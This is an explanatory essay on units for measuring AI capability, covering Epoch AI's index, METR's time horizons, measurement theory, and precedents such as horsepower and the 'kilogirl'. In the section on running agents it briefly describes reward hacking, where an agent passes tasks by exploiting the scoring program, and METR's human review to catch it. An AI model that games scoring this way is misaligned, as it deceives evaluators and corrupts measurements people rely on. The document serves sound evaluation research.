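# Units for Measuring Machine Capability

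## What a unit of machine capability has to do

A unit is a fixed amount of a quantity used to measure other amounts of it, as the metre is used to measure length. Machine capability, meaning what an AI system can get done, has no agreed unit. People still make claims that need one, such as that this year's system is twice as capable as last year's, or that progress is speeding up. Several candidate units are in use, and the same systems can look very different depending on which one is used.

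Two charts show how different. Each plots AI systems by release date, and only the vertical axis changes. The first uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score per system that the research group Epoch AI fits to results on many tests. The second uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is roughly the length of task, in human working time, at which a system succeeds half the time. The best index scores climb along a nearly straight line, though Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports one upward bend in it, in April 2024. The horizons, plotted in hours, lie flat along the bottom for years and then shoot upward. Here are five systems from both charts, with the horizons that METR (2026) published in January:

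| System | Release | Index score | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.6 | 60 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 146.8 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 | 320 |

(METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting in March 2026, so the horizons are no longer exact.)

Whether the advance from GPT-4 to o3 was bigger than the one from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 depends on the unit. The first took 25 months and added 21 index points and just under two hours of horizon. The second took seven months and added 3 points and more than three hours. The first advance is over six times as large as the second in index points, but the second is about 70% larger in hours.

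The index chart is right if a point stands for the same amount of improvement at 125 as at 150, and the hours chart is right if lengthening the horizon from one hour to two is as much of an improvement as lengthening it from four to five. They can't both be right about the same quantity, and possibly neither is. The charts alone can't settle the question, because anyone can stretch or compress a vertical axis without changing the facts about the systems.

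### Models, agents and benchmarks

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. Further training makes it useful for tasks such as answering questions and writing code. All five systems in the table are language models. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the others.

An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it step after step until the job ends. The scaffold affects the result, so a horizon applies to a model in a particular set-up. When METR moved its tests from one software system to another and kept the tasks the same, the estimated horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 for GPT-4o and from 94 minutes to 78 for o3.

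A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Once the best systems solve nearly every task, their scores bunch near the top and the benchmark no longer separates them, which researchers call saturation. METR has had this problem with its own tasks. Of the 228 in its January 2026 set, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and by May METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The full title of METR's own write-up, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes those capabilities as "harder to measure".

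### Scores, rankings and units

A benchmark score usually isn't a measurement in units, though it can look like one. Suppose a benchmark has 150 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. System A solves 148 easy tasks and 2 hard ones, for a score of 75%. System B solves all the easy tasks and 10 hard ones, for a score of 80%, so B looks slightly better. If the easy tasks are removed, A scores 4% and B scores 20%, so B looks five times as good, even though neither system has changed. B ranks above A in both cases, but the size of the gap depends on which tasks the benchmark includes.

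*Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI testing, similarly criticizes evaluators for treating scores as measurements of capability without specifying what "capability" means on the benchmark. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, describes measurement as a mapping from things in the world to numbers that preserves the relations between the things. For AI the basic relation would be "is at least as capable as", and Perrier warns that there can be little basis for ordering systems when "capability" covers many loosely related attributes. If A is better at law and B is better at chemistry, even ranking them requires somebody to decide how much weight each subject gets.

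Temperature scales show what a scale can provide beyond order. You can tell hot bathwater from warm by hand, but that gives only an order. A Celsius thermometer adds equal intervals, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. It still doesn't make 20 degrees twice as hot as 10. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. Ratios need a true zero, where none of the quantity is left. The Kelvin scale has one, and on it the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, a difference of about 3.5%.

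The Epoch Capabilities Index has no true zero. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and it could have picked any other pair of numbers. Dividing GPT-5's 150 by GPT-4's 125.8 therefore doesn't show a 19% improvement, just as 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. Time horizons, measured in minutes of human work, do have a true zero, so GPT-5's 214 minutes is 77% longer than o3's 121. But this makes GPT-5 77% more capable only if capability grows in proportion to those minutes, which needs separate evidence.

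### Logarithmic axes and the logistic curve

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal multiplications rather than the equal additions of an ordinary axis, so 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 are evenly spaced. A base-2 logarithm counts doublings. The base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, because 1 doubles three times to reach 8. Anything that doubles at a steady pace forms a straight line when plotted against time on a logarithmic axis, and its doubling time is the time elapsed divided by the number of doublings. A horizon that grew from 4 minutes to 32 minutes in 21 months would have doubled three times, once every seven months.

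Measured in doublings, the advances in the table look much less dramatic than they do in the second chart. GPT-4 to o3 is about 5.1 doublings, and o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 is about 1.4, so the first advance is the larger one, as it was in index points.

Reliability has a logarithmic scale too. Engineers count it in "nines", so a 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine cuts failures by a factor of ten. METR, in a review of possible capability metrics, points out that the last few percent can be worth far more than the same gain in the middle, and a count of nines reflects this. Going from 40% to 45% adds 0.04 of a nine, while 90% to 95% adds 0.3.

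The logistic curve does a different job. It is an S-shaped curve that turns the gap between a system's ability and a task's difficulty into a chance of success. Odds make it easiest to follow, that is, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Suppose that each unit of ability doubles the odds:

| Ability minus difficulty | Odds | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
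| −1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 to 1 | 89% |

Every step multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, goes up by the same amount each time. The percentages don't. They move fast in the middle and crawl near the ends. Statisticians usually let one unit multiply the odds by the number e, about 2.72, rather than by 2, which gives the formula

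chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability)).

Both charts use this curve. METR fits one for each agent, with the logarithm of human task time as the difficulty, and reads off the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. Epoch AI fits one for each benchmark. Saturation corresponds to the flat ends of the curve, since systems of quite different ability get almost the same score near 100%.

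The choice of curve, which statisticians call a link function, is an assumption that determines how large a gap in ability a given gap in scores represents. Suppose a system improves from 50% to 67% on a benchmark, and later from 80% to 89%. In percentage points, the first gain is about twice the second. In log-odds the two are equal, since each doubles the odds. In nines the second is larger, 0.26 against 0.18. Which gain was bigger depends on the scale, and the scores alone don't determine which scale to use. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, justifies its S-curve by noting that benchmark scores follow a roughly S-shaped path over time and as computation grows. That is some evidence, but many S-shaped curves would fit such a rough pattern, and they would space the systems differently.

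### Two senses of "natural unit"

A "natural unit" of capability may mean either of two things. In physics, a natural unit is one fixed by nature, such as the electric charge of a proton, which is the same in every laboratory and which another civilisation could discover independently. In everyday talk, a natural unit is one that needs no explaining, like an hour or a day's wages.

Nobody has found a natural unit of capability comparable to the proton's charge, but that may matter less than it seems. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that many respectable units began as agreements. The metre was first defined as a fraction of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and temperature scales were built around the freezing and boiling points of water. They see no objection in principle to defining units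 of cognitive capability the same way, with human performance as the reference. But people differ a great deal from one another, which makes human performance a less stable reference than the boiling point of water at a given pressure.

Most human-based units rely on the everyday sense, and METR gives a decent argument for it. If an agent's horizon were stable across tasks, anyone who knew how long a new task takes a person could predict whether the agent would manage it, without running a test. That stability is a large assumption. Familiar words are also easy to misread. METR has to explain on its page that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent works alone for two hours or can do everything a person can do in that time.

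### Five tests

The same five questions apply to every candidate unit. The first three together cover invariance, which means that one unit stands for the same amount regardless of task domain, model generation or point on the scale.

1. Does the unit keep its size across task domains? An hour of programming and an hour of legal drafting are equally long, but they may not be equally hard for a machine. METR expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, meaning several factors of ten.

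2. Does it keep its size across model generations? When METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. A good part of that apparent speed-up came from the ruler.

3. Does it keep its size along its own scale? Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data without assuming that each multiplication of human time adds the same difficulty for AI. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a factor of ten.

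4. Do different measurers get the same number? ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats the human completion times. Doubling times moved by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were shakier: counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which uses language models as reference machines for setting difficulty, describes what agreement should look like on a scale with a true zero. Two reference machines may disagree by a constant factor, as kelvin and rankine do (rankine counts Fahrenheit-sized degrees from absolute zero), and by nothing else.

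5. Are its assumptions stated? *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does well here. It assumes that one number can capture a model's capability, admits outright that this is false, and gives simplicity as the reason for going ahead. The admission doesn't repair the assumption, but it tells a reader where to push.

### The order of work

A unit that fails one of these tests may still be adequate for a particular claim. ErnestScribbler's results are a serious problem for anyone who needs to know whether a system's horizon is two hours or four, but much less of a problem for someone who only wants the doubling time. The first step is therefore to state the claim, followed by choosing the unit, collecting the data, computing the result, checking invariance, and cross-checking against another unit.

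The claim that AI progress sped up in 2024 compares two rates, so testing it requires a unit with equal intervals but not a true zero. Index points qualify if Epoch AI is right that a 10-point gain is as impressive from 100 as from 140. The data are the scores and release dates of the leading models, and the computation is fitting a trend line whose slope can change. Epoch AI did this and found growth 90% faster from April 2024. The invariance check is whether the benchmarks changed at about the same time as the models, because new benchmarks that separate models more sharply could change the slope by themselves.

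A cross-check in another unit, METR's time horizons, also shows growth speeding up, by 40%, though not until October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compared four measures and found no speed-up in one of them, an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write machine-learning code. A single straight line fitted that index best. Epoch AI tentatively attributes this to WeirdML's unusually tight limit of five attempts to submit working code. If so, the claim of a speed-up needs rewording, because it may hold only for models that are allowed enough attempts.

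## Horsepower and other units based on replaced labour

Engine builders compared steam engines with horses long before anyone compared AI systems with people, and engineers still use the resulting unit, the horsepower. It is the best precedent for measuring a machine by the labour it replaces. One horsepower is now a fixed amount of power, about 746 watts, and its definition no longer depends on horses.

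### From mine horses to 33,000 foot-pounds

The comparison of engines with horses goes back at least to 1702, when the inventor Thomas Savery, in *The Miner's Friend*, tried to sell a steam pump to mine owners who drained their pits with horses. An owner who wanted two horses always at work had to keep ten or twelve, presumably because they worked in shifts. Savery therefore credited an engine that raised as much water as two horses working together with the labour of ten or twelve. *Age of Invention*, a history newsletter, points out that this was more than eighty years before James Watt's horsepower.

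The figure of two horses measures the rate at which the engine raises water, while ten or twelve is the number of horses the owner can stop feeding. The second figure is five or six times the first for the same engine, so a salesman will naturally prefer it.

Watt, a Scottish engineer, needed a figure for a different commercial reason. He and his business partner, Matthew Boulton, sold an engine that burned much less coal than the older Newcomen engine, and they charged customers a third of what they saved on coal. This worked for mines that already had a Newcomen engine, but not for mill owners who used horses and had no coal bill to reduce. Demand from mill owners was growing. In June 1781 Boulton wrote that people in London, Manchester and Birmingham were "steam mill mad", according to *Publisher's Note*, a guide to the firm's archive. To tell these customers what size of engine they needed,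 the firm had to know how much work a horse did.

Watt's calculation starts from a horse walking in a circle to turn a mill. The circle has a radius of 12 feet, the horse goes round 144 times an hour, or 2.4 times a minute, and Watt judged that it pulls with a force of 180 pounds. Work is force times distance, and a foot-pound is the work of lifting one pound by one foot. So:

- distance per turn = 2 × π × 12 ≈ 75.4 feet
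- speed = 75.4 × 2.4 ≈ 181 feet per minute
- power = 181 × 180 ≈ 32,600 foot-pounds per minute

Boulton and Watt rounded this to 33,000, which didn't matter because the inputs were imprecise. BBC Science Focus' *How much horsepower does a horse have?* puts the pace at around 2.5 turns a minute, which would give about 33,900.

Other stories give different origins for the number. *Mechanical Horse-Power*, from the early motor-trade paper Commercial Motor, says the firm tested strong London brewery horses, which raised 150 pounds on a cord over a pulley. At 2.5 miles an hour, that comes to exactly 33,000 foot-pounds a minute. *Origin of "Horse-Power"* (1937), from New Zealand's Evening Post, says Watt estimated 22,000 for an average cart horse, based on the experience of a millwright named Wrigley, and then added 50% to give customers good value. These accounts can't all be right, but they agree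 on the 33,000, which was all a buyer needed to know.

Other engineers got quite different answers. Chest of Books' *Horse Power*, a reference entry, collects several of them, and an old article in Utah Digital Newspapers adds the engineer Rennie's:

| Estimate | Foot-pounds per minute | Share of Watt's figure |
|---|---|---|
| D'Aubuisson, for mine horses at Freiberg | 16,440 | 0.50 |
| Smeaton | about 22,000 | 0.67 |
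| Rennie, for an average draught horse | about 23,000 | 0.70 |
| Tredgold | 27,500 | 0.83 |
| Watt | 33,000 | 1.00 |
| Desaguliers | 44,000 | 1.33 |

John Desaguliers's and John Smeaton's estimates, both made before Watt's, differ by a factor of two. Some of the spread must come from the animals and the working conditions. D'Aubuisson's horses were average-sized and worked two four-hour shifts a day, while Watt's were among the strongest in London, according to the brewery account. A high figure favoured the customer, because an engine sold as equal to ten horses would then outwork ten ordinary ones. Commercial Motor's writer wonders whether Boulton and Watt were just "unusually honest".

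### How much power a horse has

Watt's figure is about right for a good horse working a full day. BBC Science Focus gives an average of roughly one horsepower for a healthy draught horse. D'Aubuisson's mine horses produced half that, so a fair range for sustained work is perhaps half to one horsepower.

A horse can produce much more than one horsepower in a short effort. In the early 1920s, engineers at Iowa State built a dynamometer, a machine for measuring pulling force, to test teams of horses. Earlier versions could measure only the force that keeps a load moving, but the new one also measured the greater force needed to start it, according to Iowa State University's *From the Collections* (2020). In a 1993 letter to *Nature*, the biologists R. D. Stevenson and R. J. Wassersug used data from the 1925 Iowa State Fair to calculate that a horse can briefly exert up to 14.9 horsepower, according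 to BBC Science Focus. They also calculated a theoretical maximum of 18,000 watts, or about 24 horsepower, from the power that a kilogram of muscle can deliver. In 2023, a single horse tested on a modified dynamometer reached 5.7 horsepower.

So a horse may produce anywhere from half a horsepower to fifteen, depending on the horse and how long it has to keep going, which makes the unit a poor description of horses.

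### Why the unit worked anyway

A horse and a steam engine can turn the same mill shaft. The miller pays for the turning, which anyone can measure as a force applied over a distance in a given time, without knowing what is turning the shaft. This is a big advantage of horsepower as a unit, and it doesn't depend on how accurately Watt estimated the power of a horse.

The firm then fixed one horsepower at 33,000 foot-pounds a minute, so an engineer could test an engine with weights and a clock. Engine ratings would not have to change if somebody later showed that the average horse manages only 23,000. Before long, most buyers of engines weren't replacing horses, and the accuracy of the original estimate was only of historical interest.

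Mechanical work also converts from one form to another and adds up. Lifting 33,000 pounds by one foot takes the same work as lifting 330 pounds by 100 feet, and gears or levers can convert one into the other with some loss to friction. Savery was already relying on this in 1702. His engine could only pump water, so to drive a mill he proposed pumping water up and letting it fall on a water wheel, because he held that falling water has a force equal to the force that raised it. A horsepower is therefore the same amount in a corn mill as in a cotton mill, and two five-horsepower engines pulling one load together deliver ten horsepower, minus losses to friction.

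But a fixed definition isn't enough if nobody can measure the quantity directly. Boulton and Watt had no instrument for the steam pressure inside a working cylinder, so they calculated a "nominal horsepower" from the size of the engine. Their formula assumed a pressure of 7 pounds per square inch and a standard piston speed:

nominal horsepower = 7 × piston area × 128 × ∛(stroke) / 33,000

with the area in square inches and the stroke in feet. This was tolerable while engines resembled the ones Watt built. Then steam pressures rose, and the formula stopped tracking the power. The paddle steamer HMS Dee had a nominal horsepower of 200, and the later ironclad HMS Penelope had 600, which makes the second engine look three times as powerful. Measurements of the actual pressure in the cylinders gave 272 and 4,703, a ratio of 17. The horsepower itself hadn't changed. Engineers had been using a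 stand-in for it that only worked for one generation of machines, and the cure was an instrument, the engine indicator, which recorded the pressure.

Britain taxed cars on a horsepower figure calculated from the number and diameter of their cylinders, but not the length of the piston's stroke. Manufacturers responded by building engines with narrow cylinders and long strokes, which kept the taxable figure low but limited engine speed.

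### What the figure leaves out

Even with a correct horsepower figure, a buyer can't tell how many horses an engine will replace. *Horse Power* (Jedele, 2022), an article for the Henry Ford museum, describes a ten-horsepower steam engine that could run the same farm equipment as a two-horse treadmill. Farmers came to allow three engine horsepower for every horse. One reason is that makers often quoted the power reaching the machine at its ideal speed, before losses on the way to the work. The other is that a horse that averages one horsepower can produce many times that for a few seconds when the load sticks.

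For Savery's mine owner, by contrast, an engine that matched one horse at work could replace five or six in the stable, because pumping is steady and goes on around the clock. On the farm, the same engine would have replaced about a third of a horse. The comparison is rough, because nobody measured Savery's horses, but it suggests that the number of horses an engine replaced could differ by a factor of fifteen or more between two jobs, even with no error in the unit.

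An engine can replace more horses than its rated horsepower, largely because horses need rest. *The steam engine*, an engineering treatise, defines a horse's day's work as one horsepower for eight hours, so a one-horsepower engine running day and night does three days' work in every 24 hours. *Commercial Motor* notes that a two-horsepower engine will still be working at its full rate when two horses are close to exhaustion.

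Horsepower also leaves out the horse's own advantages. In *Testing draft horses*, Collins and Caine observe that animals, viewed as machines, are "self-feeding, self-controlling, self-maintaining and self-reproducing", and get more work out of a given weight of fuel than any motor of the time. A horse can also step around a rock and cross soft ground. A stationary steam engine can do neither, and it needs somebody to tend the fire, though Savery boasted of having boys of thirteen or fourteen who did this perfectly well. Horsepower is still a valid measure of mechanical power, but a ten-horsepower engine cannot necessarily do the job of ten horses.

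### Candlepower

Gaslight was likewise measured against the candles it replaced, because buyers of gas wanted to know how many candles' worth of light they were getting. In 1860, British law defined the standard candle as one made of pure spermaceti, a wax from sperm whales, and burning at 120 grains (7.8 grams) an hour. To measure a lamp, an observer lit one surface with the candle and another beside it with the lamp, then moved the lights until the two surfaces looked equally bright. The light reaching a surface falls with the square of the distance, so a lamp that matched the candle from twice as far away had four candlepower.

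Candles are hard to make identical, so more reproducible standards replaced them. In 1890 the German gas industry adopted the Hefner lamp, which burned a single chemical, amyl acetate, with a flame exactly 40 millimetres high. Today's unit, the candela, is defined by assigning a fixed numerical brightness to a given power of green light. One old candlepower equals 0.981 candela.

This unit still depends on people more than horsepower depends on horses. Brightness depends on the human eye, which responds more strongly to green than to deep red or violet, so engineers weight each wavelength by a standard curve of the eye's sensitivity. Because the curve describes an agreed observer, they don't need a new panel of viewers for each lamp. A unit can apparently depend on human perception as long as everyone uses the same fixed description of it.

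### The kilogirl

The closest precedent for measuring mental work is the "kilogirl", which has a much weaker record than horsepower. Until electronic machines took over, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Smithsonian Magazine, drawing on the historian David Alan Grier, reports that about half of them were women by 1944. It also reports that one contractor of the Applied Mathematics Panel, a wartime American research body, used "kilogirl" for 1,000 hours of women's calculation, and that an astronomer spoke of "girl-years".

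There is little evidence for the claim, sometimes made in popular accounts, that early electronic computers were rated in kilogirls. David Skinner's review of Grier's book *When Computers Were Human* in The New Atlantis, in a passage quoted by the blog suttonhoo (2006), describes mathematicians estimating the power of machines in girl-years and calling a unit of machine labour a "kilo-girl". The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Before computers, there were these humans*, attributes "girl hours" and "kilo-girl-hours" to a single scientist. These accounts rely on the same book, but they disagree on whether a kilogirl measures women's time or a machine's output. None gives a conversion rate, a specification or a machine rated in the unit. The safest conclusion is that a few people used the word as shorthand when estimating labour, and that it never became a working unit as horsepower did.

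An hour of a human computer's time would have needed a much more precise definition to serve as a unit, because the amount of arithmetic done in that hour varied greatly with the equipment used. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes a person about eight minutes with pen and paper. An electromechanical desk calculator of the 1940s did it in about ten seconds.

The arithmetic, however, was well suited to measurement. A multiplication is the same whoever does it, and human computers followed fixed rules, with large calculations split into small parts for many people to do at once. Engineers counted the operations a machine performed per second, a unit defined without reference to a human worker, just as the foot-pound is defined without reference to a horse.

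### When the labourer can drop out

Horsepower became a physical unit because the buyer wanted something that exists apart from the worker, and engineers could measure it on the machine. They also agreed on a fixed amount of it, and different jobs could be converted into one another at known rates, so the amounts could be added. Candlepower met these conditions only after better standards replaced the candle. People could count the kilogirl's output, but nobody seems to have fixed how much of it a girl-hour contained.

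One horsepower is 33,000 foot-pounds per minute, but an hour of human task time does not correspond to any fixed amount of work. To find out how many hours a new task represents, somebody has to have people do it or estimate how long they would take. No instrument can measure those hours from an AI system's output. Hours can be added to calculate a payroll, but they don't add up as a measure of difficulty. A system that completes eight separate one-hour tasks may still fail at one task that takes a person eight hours, and there is no known way to convert between the two.

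## How to measure capability in human task time

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure AI systems in hours of human work. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long humans take to complete tasks that METR predicts the agent will succeed at half the time. Its 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate. METR pays people to do the tasks and times them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the procedure, which involves many choices about tasks, people and statistics. Some of these choices can change a horizon by a factor of two or more.

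### Choosing the tasks

Each task has to be self-contained, with written instructions and a clear criterion of success that a program can check. The 170 tasks in the 2025 paper came from three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Human time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in a programmer's work |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Varied software tasks |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Machine-learning research engineering |

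One of the shortest tasks is to pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to write code that makes a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

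METR includes tasks that take seconds so that it can measure old models. GPT-2, released in 2019, has a horizon of two seconds, so there would be almost nothing to measure on longer tasks. The early part of METR's trend therefore rests on very short tasks. To check whether this distorts the result, Kwa and colleagues dropped the SWAA tasks and looked only at 2023 to 2025. Growth was about 20% faster than over the whole period, so the very short tasks don't seem to create the trend.

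METR also requires that a single task not split trivially into independent pieces, because otherwise anyone could lengthen a horizon by combining short tasks. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is debugging a complicated system in which each fix exposes a new problem.

METR groups tasks that are close variants of one another into families. It weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of nine tasks counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

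### Timing the people

The 2025 paper used more than 800 timed attempts, or baselines, totaling 2,529 hours. The baseliners were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally got the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to work as fast as they could.

For each task, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times by multiplying the n times together and taking the nth root. If one baseliner needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. The geometric mean suits the later steps because it is the midpoint on a logarithmic axis, and it gives one very slow person less influence than the ordinary average does.

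How much the baseliner knows in advance makes the biggest difference. METR's baseliners are good engineers who have never seen the project, and METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would. A task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes, so the same agent could have a horizon of two hours or of a few minutes, depending on whose times METR uses.

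METR averages the times of successful attempts only, which were 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that the people who failed would presumably have needed longer, so the recorded times are too short for an average baseliner. Different engineers also succeeded at different tasks, so each task's recorded time describes whoever did well on it. Correcting for this lengthens the horizons, by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

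When a task has no usable human time, for instance because too few people succeeded, METR uses an expert's estimate. It did so for 21 tasks in the 2025 paper, and Nguyen and Fithian put the share at 29% in the later set of 228. Cotra (2026) says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that these estimates are more common among the long tasks. Those tasks determine the horizons of the newest models.

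Human task times can also depend on whether baseliners may use AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's method to a different benchmark, notes that RE-Bench baseliners could use language models. Its own times are a language model's estimates of how long a median AI researcher would take without AI help. People with AI help should finish sooner, which gives the same agent a shorter horizon. The unit could also drift, because people get more done in an hour of assisted work as the assistants improve.

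### Running the agent

METR first tries the new model on a small practice set of tasks, picks a scaffold and fixes faults unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the agent on the test set, about eight times per task in the 2025 paper and six in later evaluations. Each run has a limit on time and on how much text the model may process.

METR counts every run as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, METR sets a threshold meant to represent human performance. For RE-Bench, the threshold is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours.

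Human reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent passes by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the task. Missed cases lengthen the measured horizon. METR also checks whether the agent's budget was too small, since that would shorten the horizon. The whole evaluation takes at least one to two weeks.

### Fitting the curve

METR now has a human time for each task and a set of successes and failures for each agent. It fits a logistic curve to them:

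chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the human time of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The difference log₂ h − log₂ t is the number of doublings from t to h. When t equals h, the difference is zero and the chance of success is 50%.

An agent with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling has a 77% chance of success on a one-hour task. One hour is two doublings below the horizon, so the log-odds of success are 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the odds are e^1.2, or about 3.3 to 1. On a 16-hour task, which is two doublings above the horizon, the log-odds are −1.2 and the chance is 23%.

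| Human time of task | Doublings below the horizon | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 | 92% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 77% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 16 hours | −2 | 23% |
| 64 hours | −4 | 8% |

For the 80% horizon, the odds of success must be 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, and dividing that by 0.6 gives about 2.3 doublings. Halving four hours 2.3 times gives about 48 minutes.

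METR has to work in the other direction, from results to horizon. Suppose an agent succeeds on 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of sixteen-hour tasks. Its log-odds fall from 1.2 to −1.2 over four doublings, so the slope is 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. The log-odds reach zero halfway, at four hours. With many tasks of different lengths, no curve fits every result exactly, so METR uses the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely.

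METR gives each agent its own slope, so two agents with the same 50% horizon can have quite different 80% horizons. With a slope of 0.4 instead of 0.6, the agent above would have an 80% horizon of about 22 minutes instead of 48. Nguyen and Fithian found that a single slope shared by all agents predicts results better than METR's version on 11 of 12 measures. If a shared slope is right, every agent's 80% horizon is the same fixed fraction of its 50% horizon, and reporting both adds no information about the agent.

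The slope matters most when there are few tasks near the 50% point. An agent that completes 80% of two-hour tasks has a horizon of about 10 hours if the slope is 0.6, and nearly 14 hours if it is 0.5. The mistake METR corrected in March 2026 was in the regularization, a penalty that stops a fitting program from choosing extreme values. In February, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14.5 hours. The correction, which involved no new model runs or human timings, lowered the estimate to about 12 hours, according to Cotra, who works at METR.

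### What the horizon means for a single task

On tasks near its 50% horizon, an agent tends to succeed consistently on some and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original task set. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone with a particular two-hour task in mind may therefore learn more from trying the agent on it a few times than from the horizon.

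The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions and look up fewer things. An agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a task that takes people two hours in half an hour, or it might run for a whole day on a harder task without making progress.

An eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do a person's job for a day, because most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when an automatic test does. The tasks used to measure horizons are also mostly from software, and horizons in other fields can be much longer or shorter.

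Anyone planning to rely on an agent will want more than 50% reliability. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but grew at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days compared with 207 for the 50% horizons. Horizons at higher reliability levels can't be measured for now. In the worked example, the 99% horizon would be about 71 seconds, so measuring it would take a great many very short tasks. The tasks would also have to be nearly flawless, since an agent can't reach 99% if 2% of them are broken.

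### Error bars and the November 2026 reanalysis

METR calculates its error bars with a bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. It draws task families at random, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks. It then fits the curves again and repeats the process 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval.

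These intervals are wide for individual models, and the errors tend to go in the same direction for all of them. If METR picked tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the growth rate would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope of the trend more than any single horizon. Their estimated doubling time is 207 days, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

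The bootstrap treats the human times as exactly known, so it leaves out any error in them. ErnestScribbler added this uncertainty in a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong on November 29, 2026. It comes from tasks with only a few attempts, from failed attempts, and from tasks where no human succeeded and METR had to guess the time. The confidence intervals on horizons became only 14% wider, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

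But a systematic error in the human times is a bigger problem. If it shifted the horizons by the factor of 2.3 mentioned earlier, a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

This doesn't change the doubling time, because the same factor applies to every model. If horizons grow from 1 hour to 8 hours in a year, they double three times, or once every four months. Multiplying both horizons by 2.3 doesn't change the number of doublings.

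An error that grows with task length changes the measured doubling time. If METR's strongest baseliners did the hardest tasks, an ordinary baseliner might have taken just as long on the one-hour tasks but twice as long on the eight-hour ones. A horizon measured as growing from 1 hour to 8 in a year would then really have grown from 1 hour to 16, which is four doublings instead of three, or one every three months instead of every four. ErnestScribbler says this is the only bias that can't be tested with the public data, and has asked METR for the data needed to test it.

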